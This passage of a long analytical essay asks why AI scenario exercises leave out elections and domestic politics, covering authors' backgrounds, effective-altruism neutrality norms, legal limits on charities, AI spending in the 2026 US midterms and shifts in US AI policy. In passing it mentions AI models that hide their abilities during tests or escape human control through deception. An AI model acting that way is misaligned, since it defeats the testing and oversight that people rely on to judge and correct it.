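| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy like the modal path, but weak technology |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and institutions respond slowly |
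| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | A divided public and unresponsive institutions |

Weak technology adds 0.7 °C to the modal path, and the two groups with slow politics add 0.8 °C and 1.3 °C. In this model, political and social variables can matter at least as much as technical ones, although the combinations that produce the worst delays are uncommon. The percentages depend on the ranges Moore and colleagues chose for parameters they had little evidence about.

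Even this model, which puts politics back into climate scenarios, contains no parties, elections or changes of government. Policy is a single carbon price for the rich countries as a group, and the rest of the world follows after a delay. The price adjusts as opinion drifts, whereas in a real election a swing of one or two percentage points can replace a government that wants a higher price with one that wants none. The parameters also stay fixed within each run, and Moore and colleagues note that letting political institutions change could produce still more complex behaviour.

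### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI exercise could borrow the climate researchers' third axis fairly easily, by writing one set of technical futures and combining each with several stated policies. Their reason for using a policy-free background is harder to apply to AI. Researchers can describe a world that burns coal and oil with no climate policy, even if no such world will exist, but governments are involved in AI development from the beginning because they buy the technology, regulate chip exports and issue permits for power stations. Sorting policies by motive wouldn't help much, because a government may restrict chip sales for military advantage and slow dangerous AI research as a side effect.

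Climate scenarios also have different users. Kriegler and colleagues designed theirs largely for other researchers, who add policies before anyone uses the results to make a decision. Officials often read AI scenarios directly, so if a scenario leaves out politics, there may be no later stage at which someone adds it.

A coupled model of AI and society would have far less evidence to support it. Moore and colleagues could compare their model with years of opinion surveys and carbon prices, and with a Swedish tax that had existed for decades. AI policy has no obvious equivalent of a carbon price, a single measure of how strict a government's policy is, and most AI laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their long-term effects.

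The averaging argument is also stronger for the climate, because emissions come from many countries that vote at different times. If forty governments each had an independent, even chance of favouring strong climate policy, between 14 and 26 of them would do so about 96% of the time. Political moods spread across borders, so the real range would be wider, but a good result in one country could still offset a bad one elsewhere. The companies at the frontier of AI are mostly American and Chinese, and of those two countries only the United States holds competitive national elections, so no other country's vote can offset the result.

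## The training and professions of the authors

A simpler explanation for why AI scenario exercises leave out elections is that the people who write them never studied elections. On this account, the writers come from computer science, philosophy and forecasting, and they vary what their training taught them to measure. If so, exercises written by political scientists and former officials should include more electoral and ideological variables than those written by engineers.

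*AI 2027* has five authors, only one of whom had worked close to party politics. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress. Daniel Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy before he joined OpenAI. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean studied computer science, and Lifland is also a successful competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist.

Jake Sullivan has the opposite background. He is a lawyer who was chief counsel to a senator and worked on Hillary Clinton's 2008 and 2016 presidential campaigns before he became national security adviser. He also took part in the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States left that agreement in 2018 under Donald Trump, who had beaten Clinton in 2016, so Sullivan knew from experience that an election can undo a deal. Yet the essay he wrote with Tal Feldman has no domestic political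 axis, while *AI 2027* includes a presidential election.

The other exercises don't rescue the prediction.

| Exercise | Who wrote it | Elections in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecasters and computer scientists, with a psychiatrist and a former lobbyist | Event |
| Barnett, MIRI | Technical AI governance researchers | Not an axis |
| CFG | Think-tank researchers and foresight analysts | Not an axis |
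| GO-Science, 2023 set | Civil servants | Absent |
| GO-Science, 2026 set | Civil servants | Event |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | Policy analysts led by a former White House official | Absent |
| Sullivan and Feldman | A former national security adviser and a co-author who also went to law school | Not an axis |

Barry Pavel, who led the RAND work, served on the National Security Council staff under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, so he worked through a change of governing party. British civil servants also stay in their jobs when the government changes. These authors can't have left elections out through ignorance, but rules of political neutrality might explain the omission.

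Seven exercises are too few to confirm the prediction. People with government experience or a policy background wrote four of them. Two of the seven contain an election, one from that group and one from the other three. Even if both had been from that group, the evidence for the explanation would have been weak, because there would be a 6 in 21 chance of that result, or about 29%, if background made no difference.

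Differences in format also complicate the comparison, since an election is harder to leave out of a dated story like *AI 2027* than out of Sullivan and Feldman's grid. A fairer comparison would hold the authors constant while the content changed, and two organisations that have published twice come close. GO-Science's first set has no electoral variables, and its second has populist parties campaigning against AI. The AI Futures Project gave the election a few lines in *AI 2027* and a full chapter in *AI 2040*. The teams were not identical, but the best-known addition for *AI 2040*, Ryan Greenblatt, is a technical safety researcher. In both cases, the political content grew without any obvious change in the authors' training. AI had become a bigger public issue in the meantime, and *AI 2040* had a policy to recommend.

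### What surveys of the community record

Much of the evidence about who works on AI risk comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and funds a large share of AI safety work. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* collected 2,166 valid responses. Non-student respondents were spread roughly equally across several kinds of career, including for-profit work, non-profits, government, and a group covering think tanks, lobbying and advocacy. The last two give the community some contact with politics.

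Technical backgrounds are clearer from people's skills than from their employers. In the previous year's edition of the survey, 1,206 people listed the areas in which they had at least three years' work experience or graduate study. Software engineering came first, with 27.2% of all responses, though people could choose more than one area, so this is not the share of people with that background. At about the same time, leaders of effective altruist organisations were asked which talents the movement would need more of over five years. Government and policy came first, with 12.9% of responses, compared with about 7% for machine learning expertise. The leaders had already noticed something like the gap that the explanation describes, although a specialist in drafting regulations may know little about winning votes.

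Age might matter as well as training. In the 2020 survey, 82% of respondents were 34 or younger. A 34-year-old American who had started work at 22 would have seen the White House change party only twice during their career. People with so little experience of political turnover might underestimate it, although Pavel and Sullivan, who had plenty of experience with it, also left it out.

The surveys behind these figures cover a whole movement, including people who work on malaria or animal welfare, so they don't describe scenario authors directly. A few dozen people write the well-known AI exercises, too few to noticeably change the percentages, whatever their training.

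### Learning the field from the inside

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They ask what social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it. Studying training this way means describing practices closely rather than counting degrees. They examine these practices in four places: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

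A hypothetical computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, follow online debates and choose a career in reducing AI risk. The student might then join a technology company and keep up with the forums in the evenings. This student would learn which questions matter mostly from the group, the forums and colleagues rather than from the degree, so a politics student who followed the same path might well end up asking the same questions.

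Funding helps spread those questions. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she and her co-authors started the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. His foundation's Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. She thinks they saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind the money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a single funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Two people with different degrees may therefore apply to the same grant-maker and write for the same reader.

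This explanation is more plausible than the one based on degrees. If it is right, people outside the community should write more political exercises. Sullivan, GO-Science and the RAND team are at least partly outside it, but their exercises are no more political. The community's ideas may have reached them anyway, since Ahmed and colleagues argue that its members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. But if we assume the community has influenced every outsider who leaves out elections, no exercise could count as evidence against the explanation.

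The community also funds fellowships that should teach its members about legislatures. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, complained to Hendrix that non-profits run by effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He worries that this money crowds out other views of AI. Fellows in congressional offices see party politics every day, and might have to move to another office if their member loses an election.

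The study is limited as evidence about scenario authors. The special issue grew out of the AI ethics community, which often disagrees with the AI safety community, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf defends this as a way to help work that had met resistance elsewhere, but the paper's reviewers therefore included people who shared its critical outlook. Ahmed has since begun interviewing people who work on alignment and was due to present preliminary findings in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Interviews could show what individuals learned and where, but most alignment researchers do not write scenarios.

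Transformer's account has the same problem, as it is mainly about technical research. It describes researchers who share offices, friends and funders, and who often publish on their own forums instead of in academic journals. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep reinventing methods because they don't engage with the older field. Scenario authors could be making the same mistake with political science. But a reader commenting on the article objects that the criticism applies much less to AI governance research, where most scenario exercises come from.

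### Who reviewed the scenarios

Authors can fill gaps in their own training by consulting others, so their choice of experts matters too. CFG invited people from universities, civil society and government to comment on its drafts, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry in order to stay independent of commercial interests. It looked for a range of expertise and gives four examples, none of which is domestic politics: forecasting AI development, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks.

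CFG says it consulted 20 experts and names 18, including three of its own senior fellows. It gives affiliations for 13 of the other 15. Seven of those 13 worked at organisations that publish scenario work: three at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, two at the AI Futures Project, and one each at RAND and Convergence Analysis. Only Slavina Ancheva's entry mentions a legislature, the European Parliament. CFG also belonged to an informal group in which researchers met regularly to criticise one another's scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write one of the seven exercises and commented on another, which is another reason not to treat the seven as independent tests.

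Affiliations are only a rough guide to what someone knows. Justin Bullock is listed under Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, but he used to be a professor of public administration.

CFG first assumed that an arms race between states would end in open conflict. It added a second ending after reviewers on the panel suggested that countries might act more cautiously and stay divided for a long time without fighting. One would expect experts on geopolitics to notice a missing geopolitical outcome, but an expert on Congress might have asked who would be in charge of the American side by then and whether that would change the race.

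But the panel was not responsible for removing the 2024 election. CFG's own team drew up and narrowed the list of factors, and the first draft went to the experts in September 2024. The structured feedback sessions took place in November, the month of the vote, so the participants must have been aware of it. CFG had considered the election and rejected it for a stated reason. It does concede that its panel may have under-represented some perspectives.

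The former policymakers among RAND's 26 interviewees must also have known a good deal about elections, but, as with Sullivan, the exercise wasn't designed to use that knowledge.

### A field closer to diplomacy than to parties

A narrower version of the explanation is that many of these authors know about politics, but draw mainly on international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, and much less on the study of parties, legislatures and voters. Allan Dafoe, for example, is a political scientist who helped found AI governance as a field and set up the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. His earlier academic work was largely about the causes of war.

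This version fits the exercises much better. Six of the seven use relations between states to help define their scenarios, and none uses the winner of an election. Races, deterrence, sabotage and treaties with inspections are all familiar topics in security studies. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the explanation came from the same pattern.

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance has a part on domestic and mass politics, which covers public opinion, inequality and job losses, alongside parts on international economics and security. He and Baobao Zhang, another political scientist, then published a survey of 2,000 American adults about AI. So domestic politics was among the field's topics from early on, and later scenario authors could have taken it up.

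People trained in international relations also learn about electoral politics. Robert Putnam published his account of leaders bargaining at home and abroad in one of the discipline's main journals, and students have read it for decades. Sullivan and Feldman accept that different Chinese institutions may act differently, but argue that the country as a whole will still come close to either racing or not racing. They also warn that "domestic political support" for managing AI's risks has to keep pace with the technology. They simplified deliberately, and would probably have done the same if they had trained in electoral studies.

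The intended readers may explain the international focus better than the authors' education does. *AI 2027* has five authors, none of whom made a career in international relations, but the rivalry with China runs through the story. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2040* has the same emphasis because of the outlook of Washington policymakers. Ahmed, who studies the rivalry, told Hendrix that American policymakers connect technology so closely with national dominance that they hear criticism of technology as a threat to the country's position. An author who wants those officials to listen has good reason to write about China, whatever the author studied.

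The effect of training is hard to separate from the effects of employer and audience because the three usually come together. RAND hires security analysts to write for security officials, and a scholar of Congress who joined the team would probably receive the same brief. An exercise led by a specialist in parties, legislatures or voters would be the most informative case, but none of the seven was led by one. An organisation could test the effect of training by giving two panels CFG's original 25 factors, with the 2028 presidential election replacing the 2024 one. One panel would have CFG's mix of expertise and the other would be made up of people who study Congress and elections. Both would write for the same readers under the same limit of nine factors.

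## Political neutrality as self-image, strategy and legal duty

Authors who understand elections may still have reasons to leave them out of published exercises. Some think party politics damages clear thinking, some want to stay on good terms with both parties, and some work for organisations that could lose their legal status by taking sides. Each motive leads to the same omission in print, but they should lead to different behaviour in private. Someone who thinks politics damages reasoning will avoid it in the office too, whereas someone protecting access to ministers can analyse an election as long as nobody publishes the result. The law restricts even less, since it mostly concerns supporting or opposing candidates.

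### What the "mind-killer" advice covers

The best-known statement of the norm is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and his essays shaped the rationalist community, a movement for better reasoning that overlaps with AI safety. He argues that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they pick a side, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, even if they weigh evidence fairly at work.

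Yudkowsky's advice is narrower than his title suggests. He tells people who want to explain a point about science or reasoning not to take their example from current politics. He criticizes a puzzle from AI research: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both, so is Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle is about reasoning with conflicting rules, and any two such rules would have worked, so mentioning Republicans only distracts or annoys people. If the point is political, Yudkowsky suggests discussing Louis XVI. If the subject involves current politics, he says to go ahead, but without blaming a whole party. He adds that he isn't asking anyone to be apolitical.

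The essay gives no reason to leave elections out of an AI exercise, where they are part of the subject because the winner may sign or cancel a treaty. But more people probably know the slogan than the advice. *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), a post on the effective altruism movement's main forum, suggests that the slogan may have persuaded many members that it isn't worth trying to be rational about politics.

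The forum also has a policy on political posts. Gertler, in *Politics on the EA Forum*, accepts that politics matters for improving the world, but wants to limit its space on the forum because partisan arguments take up attention and become emotional. A reader replies in a comment that the forum's users are restrained enough that this isn't much of a danger. Low (2024) describes the policy in *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers*. Posts for or against a candidate stay off the front page, and so do neutral requests for opinions about one, since the answers tend to become advocacy. General methods for scoring any candidate can appear there. Low also says local groups can compare the parties' records on the movement's main causes, provided the organisers don't imply that the movement backs a party.

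An exercise with one future under each party could probably satisfy all of these rules. A rule meant to prevent quarrels can also indirectly mislead people about what matters. *Politics is an EA blindspot* describes newcomers who look through the forum, find almost nothing about politics, and conclude that it must only seem important.

### The example of climate policy

Low's strategic argument for neutrality is that if a cause becomes attached to one party, the other may undo the work when it wins. American climate policy is the usual example. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and the next year eight House Republicans voted for a bill to impose them. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's clean-energy tax credits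 with no Democratic votes.

Neutrality can be the better strategy when it produces laws that survive a change of government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong AI safety law backed by only one party is worth 10 units a year while that party governs and zero otherwise, and a weaker law backed by both parties is worth 6 units every year. If the parties govern equally often, the strong law is worth an average of 5 units a year, so the weaker law is better. The strong law is better only if its party governs more than 60% of the time. Anyone who chooses neutrality for this reason must first estimate who will win elections and what the winners will repeal, and the published exercises leave out this analysis.

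It is also unclear how much neutrality would have helped the climate. Fossil fuel companies had money at stake whatever environmentalists said about parties, and Republican politicians had their own reasons to oppose new taxes and regulations. AI also has an industry with money at stake and raises arguments about the role of government, so it could divide the parties even if every safety researcher kept quiet about politics.

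Individuals have careers to protect as well. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, advises people who might really work in a Republican administration to think before giving money to Democrats. He nevertheless believes the direct effects of large donations outweigh the personal downsides for almost everyone. A researcher who puts their name to a scenario in which one party causes a disaster might reasonably have the same worry about their career.

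But declaring itself neutral doesn't make an organisation neutral. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called Anthropic "left-wing" and accused it of hiring Democratic staff to lobby for President Biden's AI agenda. Yet in February 2026, an Anthropic-funded group announced advertisements for two Republican politicians.

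### What the rules allow

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code bars charities from intervening in any campaign for or against a candidate. Low lists violations such as endorsing a candidate, commenting on a candidate's fitness for office, or letting a campaign use office space. The restriction also applies to organisations that depend on grants from charities, including the charitable arm of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

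IRS guidance from 2007 lists signs that a statement about policy has become campaigning, such as naming a candidate, approving or disapproving of the candidate's position, mentioning the vote, publishing shortly before it, and choosing an issue that divides the candidates. No single sign is decisive. A scenario exercise published in 2026 that described one future under each party after 2028 would show few of these signs, since the parties haven't chosen their candidates. The legal risk would be much greater if an exercise published in October 2028 gave a higher chance of catastrophe under a named candidate, even if the estimate was honest.

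| Who | What they may not do | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | Support or oppose a candidate | Publish non-partisan analysis of elections, promote policies, and lobby to a limited extent |
| US social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Make election campaigning its main activity | Support candidates as a secondary activity |
| UK charity | Support or fund a party or candidate | Campaign for a policy that serves its charitable purpose, even if a party also supports it |
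| UK civil servant | Let party considerations decide official work, or use official resources for a party | Prepare to serve a different government |

None of these rules stops an organisation from saying that an election could change AI policy. British officials routinely plan for a change of government. Before a general election, the prime minister can authorise senior civil servants to discuss opposition parties' plans with them, so that departments are ready if the government loses. American federal agencies must also prepare briefings for a possible new administration. However, journalists would read an official document that described life under a Labour or a Conservative government as a comment on the parties.

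The rules therefore explain less about why some exercises leave politics out than about how others treat it. GO-Science cites AI documents from two presidents without saying that they belong to different parties, as one might expect from a civil service that has to work with either. The AI Futures Project, an American charity, put an election in both of its long scenarios without naming the parties. CFG, based in Brussels, cut the 2024 US election for an unrelated reason. Sullivan had left office by the time he and Feldman published their essay, so no civil service rule kept him from discussing who might win in 2028.

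Organisations can be much more cautious than the law requires, though. An organisation that breaks the American rule can lose its charitable status, while an extra political scenario brings it little benefit, so a careful lawyer will often advise leaving the scenario out. Low suggests that even groups the rules don't cover consider following them, partly to protect their chances of grants from charities later.

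### The cost of naming the parties

The Transition Integrity Project shows what can happen to an exercise that names real candidates. Rosa Brooks, a law professor, and Nils Gilman, a historian, set it up to study how the 2020 US presidential election might go wrong. In June 2020, about 100 former officials, campaign staff and other experts played through four possible results: an unclear outcome, a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow Biden win, and a win for Donald Trump in the Electoral College but not the popular vote. Teams took the roles of the two campaigns and other political actors.

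The project was right to take the possibility of a disputed result seriously. It warned that states might send rival sets of electors to Congress, and Trump's allies tried to arrange this after the real election.

In the session that Trump won, John Podesta, who had chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, played Biden and refused to concede, and western states threatened to leave the union. After the *New York Times* reported this, conservative commentators treated the game as a plan. Michael Anton, a former member of Trump's National Security Council staff, cited the project in his essay *The Coming Coup?* as a sign that Democrats were preparing to keep Trump out of office whatever the result. The organisers had wanted to reduce the danger of a disputed election, but the game gave some of Trump's supporters a new reason to distrust the result.

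The critics fairly objected that several of the Republicans who took part, such as the commentator Bill Kristol, were public opponents of Trump. The behaviour of Trump's side in the games therefore partly reflected what his opponents expected of him, and his supporters might have played it differently.

An AI exercise would probably attract less anger, because its organisers could ask how each party would vote on a safety institute's budget without asking who would accept defeat. They could also recruit loyal members of both parties to play their own side. Leaving the parties unnamed is safer still, but it makes the exercise less useful. Readers can't compare "Party A" with any real party's voting record, and they don't know which election result should worry them.

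### What organisations analyse in private

An organisation that fears this kind of attention might keep its political analysis private, in which case published exercises would understate how much their authors think about elections. *Politics is an EA blindspot* partly supports this, because it describes prominent members discussing politics "somewhat behind closed doors". In another forum discussion, *Has EA given up on politics*, one commenter thinks that members who go into politics don't advertise their motives.

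But *Politics is an EA blindspot* also suggests that most organisations do essentially no analysis of the political situation, and that the few that do don't share it even privately. It says this is why, for example, most people in the movement were completely surprised by the 2025 cuts to foreign aid. This is one member's impression, and someone outside the private conversations would have trouble telling whether organisations were keeping their analysis secret or not doing any.

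Better evidence is within reach:

- *Early drafts.* Anyone can ask GO-Science for its discarded factors under Britain's freedom of information law, although the government can withhold material on the making of policy. CFG published its own list without being asked.
- *Hiring and budgets.* An organisation that pays for polling, employs someone to follow Congress, or draws up separate budgets for each election result is analysing politics, whatever its reports contain.
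- *An anonymous survey of authors.* It could ask whether the team discussed who would win, whether anyone wrote the discussion down, and who decided to leave it out.

The survey would also help to separate the motives. If authors avoid politics because they think it damages reasoning, most will say that they never discussed it. If the reason is strategic, they will have discussed it and decided to leave it out of the published version. If the reason is legal, they will probably mention a lawyer or a funder. Private analysis would not help other people who use the exercise, such as an official in another country who downloads the scenarios, because they get only the published version.

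### Whose problem a technical problem is

Some critics think that calling a subject technical is itself a political act. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), the anthropologist James Ferguson studied a rural development project in Lesotho that the World Bank and Canada had funded. Many households there lived on wages that men sent home from South African mines, and the government had annulled the 1970 election when it was losing. The planners instead described a country of isolated farmers who needed better methods and better roads. The project largely failed to improve farming, but the road and the new offices extended the government's reach into the mountains. Ferguson argues that this growth of state power went almost unnoticed because everybody treated poverty as a technical problem, though he doesn't claim that anyone planned it.

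Tania Li, also an anthropologist, calls a similar process "rendering technical". In *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of development programmes in Indonesia, she describes experts who define a problem by what their tools can fix. They can teach poor farmers to manage their land better, but they have no tool for asking how other people came to own the land the farmers used to work, so they leave that question out of the plan.

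Critics of AI safety make the same complaint about talk of runaway machines. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. A company's engineers are the people to fix a model that behaves dangerously, but they are a poor choice if the danger is how much power the company has.

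Some on the right make a version of this charge too. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays a report in which critics say the company wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic replies that its concern about safety is authentic.

Defenders can reply that a technical claim may be true regardless of who benefits from it. Whether a model hides its abilities during a test doesn't depend on who owns it, and if it does escape control, it will harm people in both parties. Politicians who would reject a warning from an opponent may also listen to the same warning in technical language. The exercises do consider power to some extent. In *AI 2027*, voters are angry about the concentration of power, and CFG uses concentration of development as one of its two main variables.

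I think the defenders are right about the tests and the critics are right about some of the remedies. How to detect a model that hides its abilities is a technical question, but how long a country should delay useful medicines to make time for safety research, and who should bear the burden, is a political one. *AI 2040* contains both kinds of question. It estimates the chance of "a great future" under each plan, but in its scenario Americans receive far more income from AI than people abroad, so whether that future is great depends partly on whose income counts. Ferguson's warning also applies to plans for halting AI. A government with the power to stop dangerous development will also have some power to decide which companies count as dangerous, so it matters who is in government.

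### What the 2026 midterms cost

The people closest to AI safety are less apolitical than the norm implies. The forum post *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* describes a long-standing culture of avoiding partisan politics, but notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna publicly opposed Trump. They are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. In the 2019 edition of Rethink Priorities' survey of the effective altruism movement, about seven in ten respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. This lean gives the movement's organisations another reason for silence, because a scenario in which Republicans make the mistakes would look like an expression of its writers' own politics. It also makes the writers more likely to misjudge what Republicans would do.

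Spending on the November 2026 US congressional elections is a more direct test. Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the main amounts.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
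|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Spending totals vary with the method of counting. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That count covers only Congress, so it leaves out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

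According to federal records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit arm of the opposing network, on condition that none of it went towards electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, a donation for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

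According to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees also gave more than $880,000 in direct donations by the end of March 2026. The average was over $12,500 each, so roughly 70 people gave nearly all of it. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them seem to work on safety.

Both networks supported candidates from both parties, and each runs separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Two former congressmen, one Democrat and one Republican, lead Public First. The groups can fairly call themselves bipartisan, although some of their donors can't. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving over the election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Being bipartisan also doesn't make the groups indifferent to who wins.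 The two sides spent $23 million over Bores in one New York primary, so they must think it matters who holds the seat.

These donors' spending shows that people who know the industry well, including some who share the scenario writers' worries, expect the choice of legislators to affect AI policy. It doesn't show that any particular scenario writer was hiding an interest in elections, because most of the donors don't write scenarios, and the venture capitalists among them never claimed to be politically neutral.

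The networks' spending also suggests that an exercise might need to include what individual members of Congress believe about AI. Using federal records up to late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which could decide which party controlled Congress. Most went to primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and much of the rest to safe seats. The two networks spent more on Bores's primary than on any other race, even though both of its leading candidates were Democrats who campaigned on AI safety. Both networks seem to have cared more about each member's views on AI than about which party has the majority, and an exercise that simply divided its futures into Republican and Democratic ones would miss this.

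## What changes of government have done to AI policy

People who spend $23 million on one congressional primary must expect elections to affect AI policy, and the recent US record offers a way to check that expectation. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025, and Democrats won both houses of Congress from the Republicans in November 2026. Some AI policies changed direction within hours of Trump taking office, while others continued almost unchanged. Several large changes also came in the summer and autumn of 2026, under the same president and Congress.

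### An order that lasted fifteen months

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. This one used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to tell the government about their training runs, who held a model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own limits, the requirement covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing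 clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order 59th of 78 Biden actions, between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Its statement of purpose attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

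Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised. No development in AI explains the timing. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Washington, but Trump's staff had already drawn up the list of orders to repeal.

### The institute's new name

In late 2023, the Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute, a real counterpart to the national safety institute in the earlier example, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On June 3, 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. In a statement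 quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Much of the institute's work survived. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and be the industry's main government contact for testing. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the core mission as continuing under a new name. He writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, so he had a reason to stress continuity.

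The mission did shift. Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He added foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. Biden's order had covered weapons and hacking too, but it also named models that escape human control through deception. Lutnick's examples don't include that danger, although he didn't rule out testing for it.

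Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. Labour and the Trump administration have quite different politics, yet they dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. This suggests that some of the American change would have happened under a Democratic president as well.

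The testing agenda also survived in policy documents. *AGORA*, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan as a programme for removing regulations, and lists evaluations of AI systems, biosecurity measures and interpretability among the plan's priorities.

### Chip exports in both directions

Biden's Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. A week before Biden left office, it published the "diffusion" rule, which would have capped how many chips most other countries could buy. Trump's officials announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department later let G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

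Policy on China has been less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed that decision in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 11, 2026, officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. A planner who tracked only the policy would have overestimated how many of these chips China had received.

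On November 16, 2026, the department moved the other way, issuing an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule came 13 days after the midterm elections and 18 days after a scandal broke over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues report both events, but the dates alone can't show which of them prompted the rule, or whether officials had planned it before either.

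### The campaign against state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states have written most of the rules. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Biden administration did not try to preempt state AI laws. Trump's has tried repeatedly:

- On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans in Congress circulated new wording to the same end, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
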